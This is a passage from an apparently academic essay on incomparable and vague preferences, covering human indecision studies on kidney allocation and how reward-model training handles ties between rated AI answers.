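Suppose some version of the kind answer is definitely neither better nor worse than A, and definitely not equal to it, and we improve it little by little until it is definitely better than A. Because "better" is vague, some versions along the way will be definitely not worse than A but only doubtfully better. Yet if A definitely isn't better than the improved answer, and the improved answer may be better than A, that seems enough to make the improved answer better. Broome called this the collapsing principle. If it holds, the doubtful versions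 can't exist. But any vague boundary has doubtful cases, so the zone of definite incomparability can't exist either.

Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. Elson prefers large countries for a holiday and has no preference by size among the large ones or among the rest. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, while France may be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large, which contradicts its being a borderline case.

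Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, though he still finds it attractive for ordinary cases. He also argues that as the kind answer improves, it seems to come gradually closer to being better than A. Vagueness explains this easily, because the answer is better than A on more and more sharpenings. If the two were incomparable, small improvements would make no difference until the kind answer became better than A. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts Broome's argument and describes a formal model that allows for both vagueness and incommensurability. Broome has made vagueness a serious explanation of hard cases, but other explanations remain possible.

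Chang also objects to treating hard comparisons as cases of vagueness. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, you can simply decide to count him as bald, and that settles the question. If you arbitrarily decide that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the question of which is better remains open. Defenders of the vagueness account attribute this to high stakes, or to knowing that other people would decide differently. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's. Little depends on the decision, but Chang thinks the question is still open. A reader who already considers "beautiful" vague may not agree.

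The objection is more persuasive for the manuscript. A company could write into its guidelines that the more accurate answer counts as better. Raters would then know which answer to choose, but nobody would have learned whether that answer served the user better. If ties then became rarer, that would not show that vagueness had caused them, because raters who were torn over the values would follow the rule too.

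### Parity

Chang argues that two answers can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. One length or weight can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, but values also differ in quality, and Chang argues that this leaves room for a fourth relation, being on a par.

On this account, a difference in value has a size and may also have a direction. If A is better than B, the difference has some size and favours A. If they are equally good, its size is zero. If they are on a par, it has some size but favours neither. The sorbet and the pie, for example, differ a good deal in the kind of pleasure they give, but neither is better. The size plays a role similar to the sum of evidence in Flanigan and Si's model, although the two are not the same.

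Chang's main argument that the options are comparable uses Mozart and Michelangelo. She describes a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang thinks that when two things are very different, a small change in one respect can't make them incomparable if they were comparable before. If she is right, every earlier sculptor in the series is also comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.

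Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument for parity may be a sorites, an argument whose steps each seem harmless but lead to a false conclusion. For example, if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, a single grain must still be a heap. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, the chaining argument does not establish parity. Boot rejects parity and sides with Raz in taking the small-improvement argument as support for incomparability. The case for parity as a separate fourth relation is weaker than the case that some options are neither better, worse nor equal.

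Whether two options are on a par or incomparable affects how a person can rationally choose between them. Chang holds that people can't use reason to choose between incomparable options, so they pick one arbitrarily. When options are on a par, people can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason for it, or they can drift into one without committing. Raz thinks it can be rational to choose between incomparable options. On his view, you may choose a pear over a banana because you want it, even though wanting it isn't a reason that makes the pear better. Chang replies that if the want matters, it should have counted in the comparison, and if it doesn't, it can't justify the choice.

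A rater who chooses A might be doing any of these things. If the rater commits to honesty at that moment, the question helped create the preference recorded in the dataset. A rater with hundreds of pairs to judge is more likely to drift than to commit.

Rabinowicz defines parity in a way that also covers disagreement between raters. One option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either one. In the manuscript example, the raters split evenly into two fixed camps. Half of them are wrong if one answer is better, but both camps may be right if the answers are on a par, even though no individual rater is undecided.

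### Values without a common measure

Some writers on AI argue more directly for incomparability. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Isaiah Berlin suggested that kinds of liberty might clash as absolute and incommensurable values. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes from Berlin the view that no common measure ranks values such as liberty, equality, mercy and honesty, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it puts all outcomes in a single order.

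The conclusion needs another premise, because two things can lack a common unit and still have a clear order. In Chang's example, no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, but the achievement obviously contributes more. Similarly, an honest and gentle answer about the manuscript is better than a false and cruel one, and no one needs an exchange rate between honesty and kindness to see that.

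A person could even rank every possible pair of answers without having a rate of exchange between two values. For example, a rater might always prefer the more honest answer and consider kindness only when two answers are equally honest. No amount of kindness makes up for any loss of honesty, so no such rate exists. The rater can still order any list of answers from worst to best, and a developer can create a utility function for the list by numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

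Bernard Williams distinguished four claims people might mean by calling values incommensurable. The weakest is that no single currency measures every value, and the strongest is that no conflict of values has a rational solution. The weakest does not imply the strongest, but the inference does hold in the other direction. If neither of two options is better and they are not equal, no common scale can measure them both, since any scale would rank one above the other or rank them equal.

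Spizzirri also writes that some conflicts can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. That is true of many conflicts in which one option is clearly better. A rater can be sure that the manuscript's author needs to hear the truth and still regret that it will hurt. Neither the feeling of conflict nor the variety of values involved shows that the answers are incomparable. Showing this takes evidence about particular pairs, such as whether the rater's judgment changes when one answer is improved.

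### Incomplete preferences

In preference theory, the basic relation is "A is at least as good as B for this person", and the others are defined in terms of it. The person prefers A if A is at least as good as B and B isn't at least as good as A. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent. If neither is at least as good as the other, the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Preferences are complete if this last case never occurs, and incomplete otherwise.

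A single score can't represent incomplete preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes the usual approach, in which one option is at least as good as another exactly when its score is at least as high. Of any two scores, one is always at least as high as the other, so giving every answer a score makes every pair comparable. More data or a larger network can't change this, because it follows from using one number per answer.

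Suppose raters under forced choice split evenly between answers A and B, choose A+ over A 88% of the time, and split evenly between A+ and B. To fit the first two results, a reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula must give A and B equal scores and score A+ about 2 points higher than A. Those scores imply that raters would also choose A+ over B 88% of the time, but they split evenly. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are a compromise among the three results.

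| Comparison | Raters' choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 88% | 75% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 63% |
| A over B | 50% | 37% |

The fitted model gets all three wrong. It ranks the kind answer above the blunt one, although raters split evenly between them. This misfit doesn't prove that raters' preferences are incomplete, because it would also appear if every answer had a precise value and raters were more certain when comparing similar answers.

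We can represent incomplete preferences with several rankings, counting one option as at least as good as another only if all the rankings agree. Cailloux and Destercke describe this with two rankings. If one ranks by honesty and the other by kindness, A and B are incomparable, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, as the small-improvement argument requires. But this rule is very cautious, because an answer that is far more honest than B and only slightly less kind would also count as incomparable with B.

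The range of weights from the vagueness example is less strict. Under this rule, an answer is better only if it scores higher at every weight on honesty from 40% to 60%. A and B are again incomparable. But if someone rewrites the blunt answer to report the same faults gently, raising its kindness from 2 to 5, it beats B by 0.6 points at 40% and 2.4 points at 60%. A rater who can't rank A against B may easily rank the rewritten answer above B.

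Other methods use a veto. In an example from Cailloux and Destercke, one option scores 0, 0 and 2 on three criteria, and another scores 1, 1 and 0. Winning on two of the three criteria would normally rank the second option higher, but a shortfall of 2 points on any criterion blocks this, so neither option ranks above the other. A rater might reason this way about an answer that is kinder and clearer than another but leaves out too much of the truth.

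The same range of weights can represent three different situations. In the first, the rater has no exact rate of exchange between honesty and kindness. In the second, on Broome's view, the range covers the possible meanings of "better". Under each meaning, one answer is at least as good as the other, but it is indeterminate which one. In the third, the rater has a precise weight, but the developer hasn't yet collected enough comparisons to find it. Cailloux and Destercke discuss methods for this third case, which distinguish preferences that follow from the data so far from those that are merely possible. More comparisons would narrow the range in the third case, but in the first the developer would keep finding pairs that the rater can't rank.

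People with incomplete preferences can still make choices. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is rational as long as no available option is better. Suppose an apple is incomparable with both a pear and an orange, and the pear is better than the orange. Sen's rule permits the apple or the pear but not the orange. A person who follows the rule over several choices can end up with something worse than what they gave up, and money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences build on this possibility.

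The rule also permits a rater to choose A today and B tomorrow. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system that learns from those choices, because the person may choose at random and so sometimes reverse an earlier choice. A learner that assumes complete preferences can only treat the reversals as errors, even if the rater has made no mistake.

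## Indecision in moral choices collected to guide AI

Reversals are only an indirect sign that someone can't choose. Researchers can look for indecision more directly by offering people an alternative to choosing. One group did this when asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a decision that hospitals face. Software already helps match kidneys with patients, and some researchers want to train it on ordinary people's moral judgements. They usually collect forced choices and fit a formula such as Bradley–Terry to them, much as developers do with comparisons of AI answers. These studies describe each patient with only a short list of facts, which makes people's trade-offs easier to see than when they compare two pieces of text.

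### Flipping a coin for a kidney

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, recruited 122 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them the same 15 pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. Each description gave the patient's age, number of alcoholic drinks and number of child dependents. The instructions said that a patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year. Sixty participants had to pick a patient, and the other 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

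The second group chose the coin in 275 of their 930 answers (30%). A researcher who wants to know which patient people prefer could drop these answers or count each as half a vote for each patient, like the 0.5 label for ties in reward modelling. Neither method gives the same result as forced choice. The "majority patient" below is the one that more people picked. In every pair, this was the same patient for both groups.

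| How the votes are counted | Share for the majority patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin allowed, flips dropped | 89% |
| Coin allowed, each flip split in half | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who flipped the coin would have picked the majority patient about 71% of the time under forced choice. So they leaned towards one patient, though less strongly than the people who chose. Counting a flip as a half-vote loses this information. The numbers also don't fit Saravanan and colleagues' assumption that reluctant raters pick at random when they have to choose. McElfresh and colleagues report that both counts differ significantly from forced choice, but their test treated all answers as independent even though each person gave 15, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

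The gap was widest in one question where 54 of the 60 people under forced choice picked the same patient. Among the 62 people who could also flip a coin, only 22 picked that patient, while 5 picked the other and 35 flipped. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced choices would put the favourite 2.2 points ahead, which looks like a clear preference, even though most people who could flip the coin did so.

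McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They may have thought that a difference of one drink a week doesn't justify letting someone die. They weren't torn between competing considerations, such as youth and dependents, because none of the listed facts favours the heavier drinker.

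Flipping a coin also differs from pressing a "can't choose" button because the coin decides who gets the kidney. Someone who picks the coin may have decided that a lottery is fairest. McElfresh and colleagues worded the option only this way, so their data can't show how many of the people who chose it would have said they couldn't decide.

### Close, both good or both bad

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to work out why people choose to flip a coin. They gave each participant 40 randomly generated pairs. A group of 132 people could flip a coin instead of choosing, while another 132 had to choose. They left out the 26 people who never used the coin and fitted several models to the responses of each of the remaining 106.

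All the models work in the same way. Each patient has a utility, u, which is a weighted sum of age, drinks and dependents, and each person has their own weights. The model gives a score to each possible answer (A, B or flip), adds random noise, and predicts the answer with the highest total. With the type of noise they assumed, the probability of flipping is

P(flip) = exp(flip score) / (exp(A's score) + exp(B's score) + exp(flip score))

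The models differ in how they calculate the scores. The threshold λ varies from person to person, and B's score is calculated in the same way as A's, with the two patients swapped.

| Why the person flips | A's score | Flip score |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are close | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Both are bad candidates | u(A) | λ |
| Both are good candidates | u(A) | 2 × the lower utility − λ |

For example, if λ is 1 in the closeness model and 3 in the other two, the models predict the following chances of flipping.

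| Utilities of the two patients | Close | Both bad | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 58% | 16% | 58% |
| 2 and 2 | 58% | 58% | 16% |
| 4 and 2 | 27% | 24% | 4% |

Unlike the closeness model, the both-good model can distinguish two strong candidates from two weak ones, but it also requires the patients' utilities to be fairly close. Without noise, it predicts a flip only if the weaker patient's utility exceeds the threshold by more than the gap between the two utilities. For example, if patient A's utility is 8, patient B's is 5 and the threshold is 3, both patients are above the threshold, but the model doesn't predict a flip because A's score is 8 and the flip score is 7. The both-good model is therefore the nearest of the three to decisional conflict, and Flanigan and Si describe their own notion of conflict as a hybrid of the closeness and both-good models.

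McElfresh and colleagues also tried two more models. In one, included for completeness, people flip a coin when the patients are far apart. In the other, which they call conflict-based, a person flips unless one patient beats the other by a large enough margin on every attribute. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. They also tested a standard choice formula (logit), random answering and a small neural network.

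| Model | People it predicted best, coin offered | People it predicted best, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients close | 29 | 26 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| Patients far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Both bad | 8 | 1 |
| Conflict-based | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random answering | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

The neural network was the best predictor for more people than any other model, but it does not explain their indecision. For the typical person offered the coin, it did slightly worse than guessing because it had memorised the 20 training answers. Among the models that do explain indecision, the closeness model came first and the both-good model second.

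The margins are small, though. For the median participant offered the coin, the both-good model gave the actual answers a typical probability of 44%, compared with 43% for the closeness model, 41% for the standard logit and 33% for guessing. With only 20 test answers per person, luck must have decided which model did best for many participants. When McElfresh and colleagues fitted one model to a whole group, the both-good model predicted better with 20 people, but the closeness model did better when they trained on 100.

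The closeness model may also have had a technical advantage. Its scores for A and B differ by twice the difference in utility, while those in the both-good and both-bad models differ by just the difference in utility. Because the fitting procedure kept every weight between −1 and 1, the closeness model could represent firmer preferences. The far-apart model has the same advantage. These two models give opposite reasons for indecision but predicted equally well in the forced-choice group, so their success there probably had little to do with indecision.

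Some participants may have felt conflict despite the zero for the conflict-based model. Suppose A is 30 years younger than B and has two more dependents, but has one more drink. Most people would pick A without hesitation. The model scores A only on its worst attribute, the extra drink, so it predicts ordinary choices badly whatever causes the flips.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are indecisive for different reasons, and that near-equality between the options can't explain all of their indecision. The first study supports this better than the model comparison does, because most people chose to flip a coin in a case where nine out of ten would otherwise have picked the same patient.

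### What people say while they decide

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans from the general public about kidney allocation. The participants compared pairs of patients and explained their reasoning aloud. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements, and some of these six said more information about the patients might change their decision. Four changed an opinion they had given earlier in the interview.

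Half of the participants also treated some attributes in ways that a weighted sum can't capture. For example, someone might count a patient's drinking only above a certain level. For such a person, a linear model would give the wrong estimate of how close two patients are, so a clear decision might look like a near-tie.

Flanigan and Si later searched the 20 transcripts, each covering three comparisons, for signs of indecision. In one interview, a participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20. The participant worried about a child losing a parent and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

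Flanigan and Si looked for five markers of indecision, most of which did not have to be strong to count: saying the choice is hard, correcting oneself, going back and forth between the patients, hedging at length, and showing discomfort at having to choose. They coded the transcripts by hand and with a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one marker, and 8 showed markers in two or more of their three comparisons.

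These figures are weak evidence of how common conflict is. Even if the sample of 20 was random, the 8 participants (40%) are compatible with a population rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The markers are also very broad. The examples of hedging include "I guess" and "probably", which many people say about choices they find easy, and someone asked to explain a trade-off aloud will naturally talk about both sides. If every participant had a 45% chance of producing some marker in each comparison, about 17 of the 20 would show at least one, and 8 or 9 would show them in two or more comparisons. The results are therefore close to what would happen if everyone hedged almost half the time, whichever patients they were comparing.

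Keswani and colleagues counted 6 uncertain participants in the same interviews, a third of the 18 who showed a marker. Some of those 6 lacked information about the patients, so they may not have been torn between values. The transcripts do show that people can describe conflict when asked to explain a choice, which a record of the choice alone would not capture.

### Giving the same answer twice

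In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people reverse their own answers by repeating the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants had to pick a patient every time. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session, with the patients and attributes reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them.

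The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people, who saw the six repeated pairs twice per session. Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a pair. Stability averaged above 99% for the three uncontroversial pairs, but between 86% and 88% for the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who picks at random 20 times will average about 59%, because one patient usually gets more picks by chance.

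In one controversial pair, patient A had an elderly dependent, had waited longer and was underweight. Patient B was obese but would gain twice as many years of life and be able to work more. The votes split 53% to 47%. Stability averaged 86%, and we can estimate from its average and spread that two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time. That figure would be 0% if everyone had a fixed preference and 50% if everyone were torn. The split therefore came partly from stable disagreement between people and partly from people who wavered.

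The rate of wavering could be higher or lower in other groups. Participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make their choices look more stable than they were. Of the 82 people recruited, 30 answered fewer than half the questions, so the results describe the more persistent participants.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. After each choice, participants saw a confirmation window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. In the pair above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

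Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between stability and score difference was 0.43 for the controversial pairs). This result is partly circular, since the scores were fitted partly to the repeated answers, and switching between two patients pulls their scores together. Even without this problem, an unstable answer would show that the choice was close, but not whether the person was torn or indifferent.

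The instability also affected the researchers' models. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared its predictions with those of the models from the same person's other sessions. On average, two such models agreed on 80% of possible pairs. For a simulated person who followed one fixed rule, the models agreed on 89%. About half of the disagreement therefore came from having too little data, and the rest came from changes in people's answers or from reasoning that the models captured badly. A developer who surveys each person once will not see these changes and may mistake one day's answers for a settled moral view.

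### Conflict or unwillingness to be responsible

Someone may choose to flip a coin because they don't want to be the one who decides who dies. McElfresh and colleagues cite a study by Gangemi and Mancini on people's reluctance to "play god". They suggest that their own participants flipped largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps also to avoid personal responsibility, but they didn't measure either motive.

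The results give some support to the idea of responsibility avoidance. In one question, 57 of the 60 people who were forced to choose picked the same patient, so the choice was about as easy as these get. Yet when people could flip a coin instead, 7 of 62 did. The choice between patients who had three and four drinks also fits this idea. Conflict between the listed attributes can't explain why people flipped the coin there, but reluctance to take responsibility can, because "he had one drink more" is a poor justification for someone's death.

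But a fixed reluctance to decide can't be the whole explanation, because the share of people who flipped ranged from 11% to 56% across the 15 pairs. Somebody would probably die in every pair, so people who only wanted to avoid responsibility should have flipped about equally often each time. The reasons for and against each patient clearly mattered as well.

The two motives may also work together. A person with an overwhelming reason to pick one patient can point to it afterwards, and so has less responsibility to fear. When the reasons are evenly matched, the choice feels more like the person's own doing, which makes flipping a coin more attractive. Both explanations therefore predict more flips in close cases, and the coin data can't distinguish between them.

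It helps to ask about conflict separately from the choice. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019) reports three studies that did this, with 464 participants in total. In every dilemma, saving others required the participant to kill one person. Participants rated how right or wrong the killing was on a four-point scale, then rated how much conflict they had felt.

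The cases differed in how strong the reasons for killing were. In the weakest case, the participant could push a bystander with a nosebleed into a shark pool to save five people. In others, the death would save 100,000 people, or the victim would die anyway, or the victim was about to throw a grenade at a crowd. Participants reported the least conflict about the strongest cases, such as the man with the grenade. They seemed to feel the most conflict about the intermediate cases, although these did not differ significantly from the shark case.

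In the shark case, people who approved of the killing reported more conflict than those who condemned it. In the cases with the strongest reasons for killing, those who condemned it reported more. People therefore felt more conflict when they judged against the side with the better reasons. A general dislike of responsibility can't easily explain this, since the participant would do the killing in every case. But responsibility wasn't exactly the same across cases, because killing someone who is guilty, or who will die anyway, may feel easier to answer for.

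Rosas and colleagues also found that people who gave one of the two middle ratings reported more conflict than those who called the act totally right or totally wrong. A theory of conflict predicts this, but it may also reflect how people use such scales, since someone who chooses "more wrong than right" already concedes that the other side has some merit. Reaction time was a poor substitute for asking people how conflicted they felt. In the one study that measured it precisely, it correlated only weakly with reported conflict (0.28), and people who called the killing totally right took longer in some cases without reporting more conflict.

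An experiment could separate the motives by changing who is responsible while keeping the patients the same. Researchers could ask some people to decide and others only to judge what a hospital should do. People who flip a coin to avoid responsibility should do so less when judging somebody else's decision, while those torn between a patient's age and their dependents should remain torn. Alternatively, researchers could let people choose between passing the case to a doctor and saying that the reasons are too evenly matched.

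How the answer should be used depends on why people flip the coin. If they are torn between two values, the flip contains information about those values. If they think a lottery is fair, they have expressed a definite view about how the software should behave, and it could follow that view by drawing lots. If they just don't want to be responsible, the flip reveals little about which patient should get the kidney. Flanigan and Si add that people may overuse an indecision option to save effort. That motive is probably more important for paid raters who judge hundreds of answers, while fear of responsibility is probably less important, since no one's life depends on whether a rater prefers the blunt answer about a manuscript. The fact that people flipped the coin 30% of the time is therefore no reason to expect raters to decline 30% of comparisons.

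### Language models with the same option

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the kidney choices to language models. In the version without the option to flip a coin, they put each of 14 pairs to each model 60 times. The models' answers were much more uniform than people's. Across all the pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from a given model.

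When the researchers added the coin option, the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but far less often than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin with four other options: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the two are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare with all four. The study did not test these alternatives on people, so it shows only how the wording affects these models.

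All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. The results still show a risk in replacing human raters with AI models. If models like these had labelled the kidney pairs, the dataset would have contained almost no indecision, even for pairs where many people preferred not to choose.

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach indecision to four smaller open models. They fine-tuned the models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people who had the option to flip a coin in the second study by McElfresh and colleagues, then tested the models on each person's remaining 10 answers. The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 45% of the answers correctly before fine-tuning and 66% afterwards. All four models began to choose the coin regularly, which none had done before.

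But the models often flipped a coin in different cases than people did. In more than 60% of the cases where a model flipped, the person had picked a patient, and when a person flipped, the models picked a patient more than 75% of the time. If 30% of the human answers were flips, as in the first study, a model that flipped at random would be wrong in 70% of its flips. The trained models may therefore have learned how often people flip without learning much about when they do.

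Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models' only input was a description of the two patients. They had no information about the person whose answer they had to predict, and 26 of the 132 people never flipped. Even a model that predicted exactly what share of people would flip for each pair could not have predicted which people would.

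## How training handles a tie

Whether a rater's indecision reaches the model depends on how developers handle ties. They can disallow ties, delete them, count each one as half a win for each answer, or use a formula that gives ties their own probability.

Early work on learning from comparisons gave raters more options than many later datasets do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a preference for each clip and dropped the pairs that contractors couldn't compare. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, kept the same rule. Under it, a rater could have called the "begin" and "start"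 answers equally good and the two answers about the manuscript impossible to compare, and training would have used only the first pair.

### Forbidding and discarding ties

Many later datasets of chatbot answers don't accept ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from a dataset that Anthropic released. A user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, and the rater had to prefer one of two answers that each only asked what kind of running or programme the user had in mind.

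Forced-choice data doesn't show whether a rater was torn. In DPO, the model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the implied score difference between any two responses starts at zero. The first update from a torn rater's pick is therefore as strong as one from a rater who was certain.

Other developers collect weak preferences and then drop them. Meta's raters marked one answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta used only the pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" to train Llama 3, and treated those two labels as the same. The developers of Qwen2 sampled several answers and kept the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate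 Ties*. Pairs chosen this way will rarely be close.

Suppose 100 raters judge the manuscript pair, and 25 prefer the blunt answer, 15 prefer the kind one, and 60 mark a tie because they are torn. If the developer discards the ties, only 40 judgements remain, all from raters who found that one value clearly outweighed the other. The data no longer show that most raters found the case hard, and the blunt answer leads 25 to 15.

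Training can amplify such a lead. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives how the ideal trained model depends on the share p of raters who prefer an answer:

odds after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

Liu, Ge and Zhu set τ to 0.1 for DPO. At that value, a lead of 25 to 15 for the blunt answer multiplies its odds against the kind answer by about 165. If the reference model was ten times as likely to give the kind answer as the blunt one, the trained model will give the blunt answer 94% of the time, even though most raters couldn't settle the question.

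Discarding ties also makes chatbots look further apart than they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Ties were more common between closely matched chatbots, and the median tie rate was 21% among pairs separated by small margins. Counting each tie as half a vote for each chatbot reduced the smallest margins, so the paper describes estimates without ties as optimistic.

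### Half a win for each answer

With a half-win label, the loss is the average of the losses for picking A and picking B. If torn raters pick at random when forced to choose, the half-win label gives the same result on average but with less noise.

Liu, Pan and colleagues prove such an advantage under their "wisdom of the crowd" assumption, which requires the average label to equal the share of the population that prefers A, whatever scale the raters use. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, raters who may declare a tie could give A 60% wins and 40% ties, which averages 0.8 when a tie counts as half a win. In an experiment with a fixed number of training comparisons, including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward models.

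The kidney choices collected by McElfresh and colleagues don't fit this assumption. The majority patient's share of the vote changed when people could flip a coin and each flip counted as half a vote. However, choosing a coin flip is not quite the same as declaring a tie.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. By the same logic, a tie would mean half of people would prefer each answer. Raters would then have to predict what others would choose, and a rater who is torn over the manuscript may still expect most people to prefer the kind answer.

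The choice between discarding and splitting ties hardly matters in some settings. *RENEW* compared the two in three simulated environments and found small, inconsistent differences, mostly within the margin of error. A program recorded a tie whenever two predictions had exactly the same error, so these ties involved no decisional conflict.

### Formulas that include ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry formula to cover ties decades ago. Let a and b be the strengths of answers A and B, where an answer's strength is exp(score). The version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 is

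P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + νa)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(b + νa))

The parameter ν, which is at least 1, sets how common ties are. When ν is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference in score is below a threshold equal to the natural logarithm of ν.

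Davidson's version, from 1970, is

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

Here ν is 0 or greater, and ties never happen when it is 0. Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths, however common ties are. Rao and Kupper's formula doesn't have this property. Some papers, including *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), write ν where this version has 2ν, so their values of ν are twice as large as the ones here.

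Chen and colleagues assume that equally strong answers tie half the time. This requires ν to be 3 in Rao and Kupper's formula and 1 in Davidson's.

| A's lead in score | A wins (Rao–Kupper) | Tie (Rao–Kupper) | A wins (Davidson) | Tie (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 67% | 30% |

In both formulas, ties are most likely when the scores are equal and become rarer as the gap between them grows. A tie can therefore only be evidence that the answers are close in value. Like Gerasimou's deferral formula, both treat the manuscript and synonym pairs alike if the scores within each pair are equal.

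When ν = 1, Davidson's formula is identical to Gerasimou's for two options with p = 2, except that each score counts half as much. The same mathematics can therefore describe both raters who judge two answers equal and raters who can't choose between them.

A single value of ν also can't capture how often different pairs of chatbots tie in real votes, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The paper gives each pair its own parameter, then simplifies the model to avoid overfitting. A developer could do the same for pairs of answers, but the parameter, like Gerasimou's value of deferring, would show only how often raters tie on a pair, not why.

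Chatbot Arena lets voters choose "Tie" or "Tie (both bad)", and *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) adapts the Rao–Kupper formula to use both. This distinguishes ties between two bad answers from other ties, but a voter torn between two good answers still has to choose "Tie", the same option as a voter who is indifferent.

### Six results for the manuscript

How training handles ties can determine which answer the trained model gives. The table below compares the methods on the same 100 raters, of whom 25 prefer the blunt answer, 15 prefer the kind one and 60 are torn. It assumes that the scores fit this pair alone, that training reaches its ideal solution with τ at 0.1, and that the reference model was ten times as likely to give the kind answer as the blunt one.

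| Treatment of the 60 torn raters | Blunt answer's lead in score | Chance of the blunt answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose, and pick at random | 0.20 | 43% |
| Forced to choose, and 71% pick the blunt answer | 0.74 | 99% |
| Discarded | 0.51 | 94% |
| Half a win for each answer | 0.20 | 43% |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.25 | 55% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.40 | 85% |

The 71% is the kidney study's estimate of how coin-flippers would lean if forced to choose. Raters of AI answers may lean less, or towards the other answer. The differences also depend heavily on τ. If τ were 1 instead of 0.1, the blunt answer's chance would be between 11% and 17% in every row.

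If all 100 raters were torn and marked a tie, the half-win label and both formulas would give the answers equal scores, and the model would keep favouring the kind answer ten to one. If the developer discarded the ties, the dataset would contain nothing about the pair, and the model's answer would depend on what it had learned from other comparisons.

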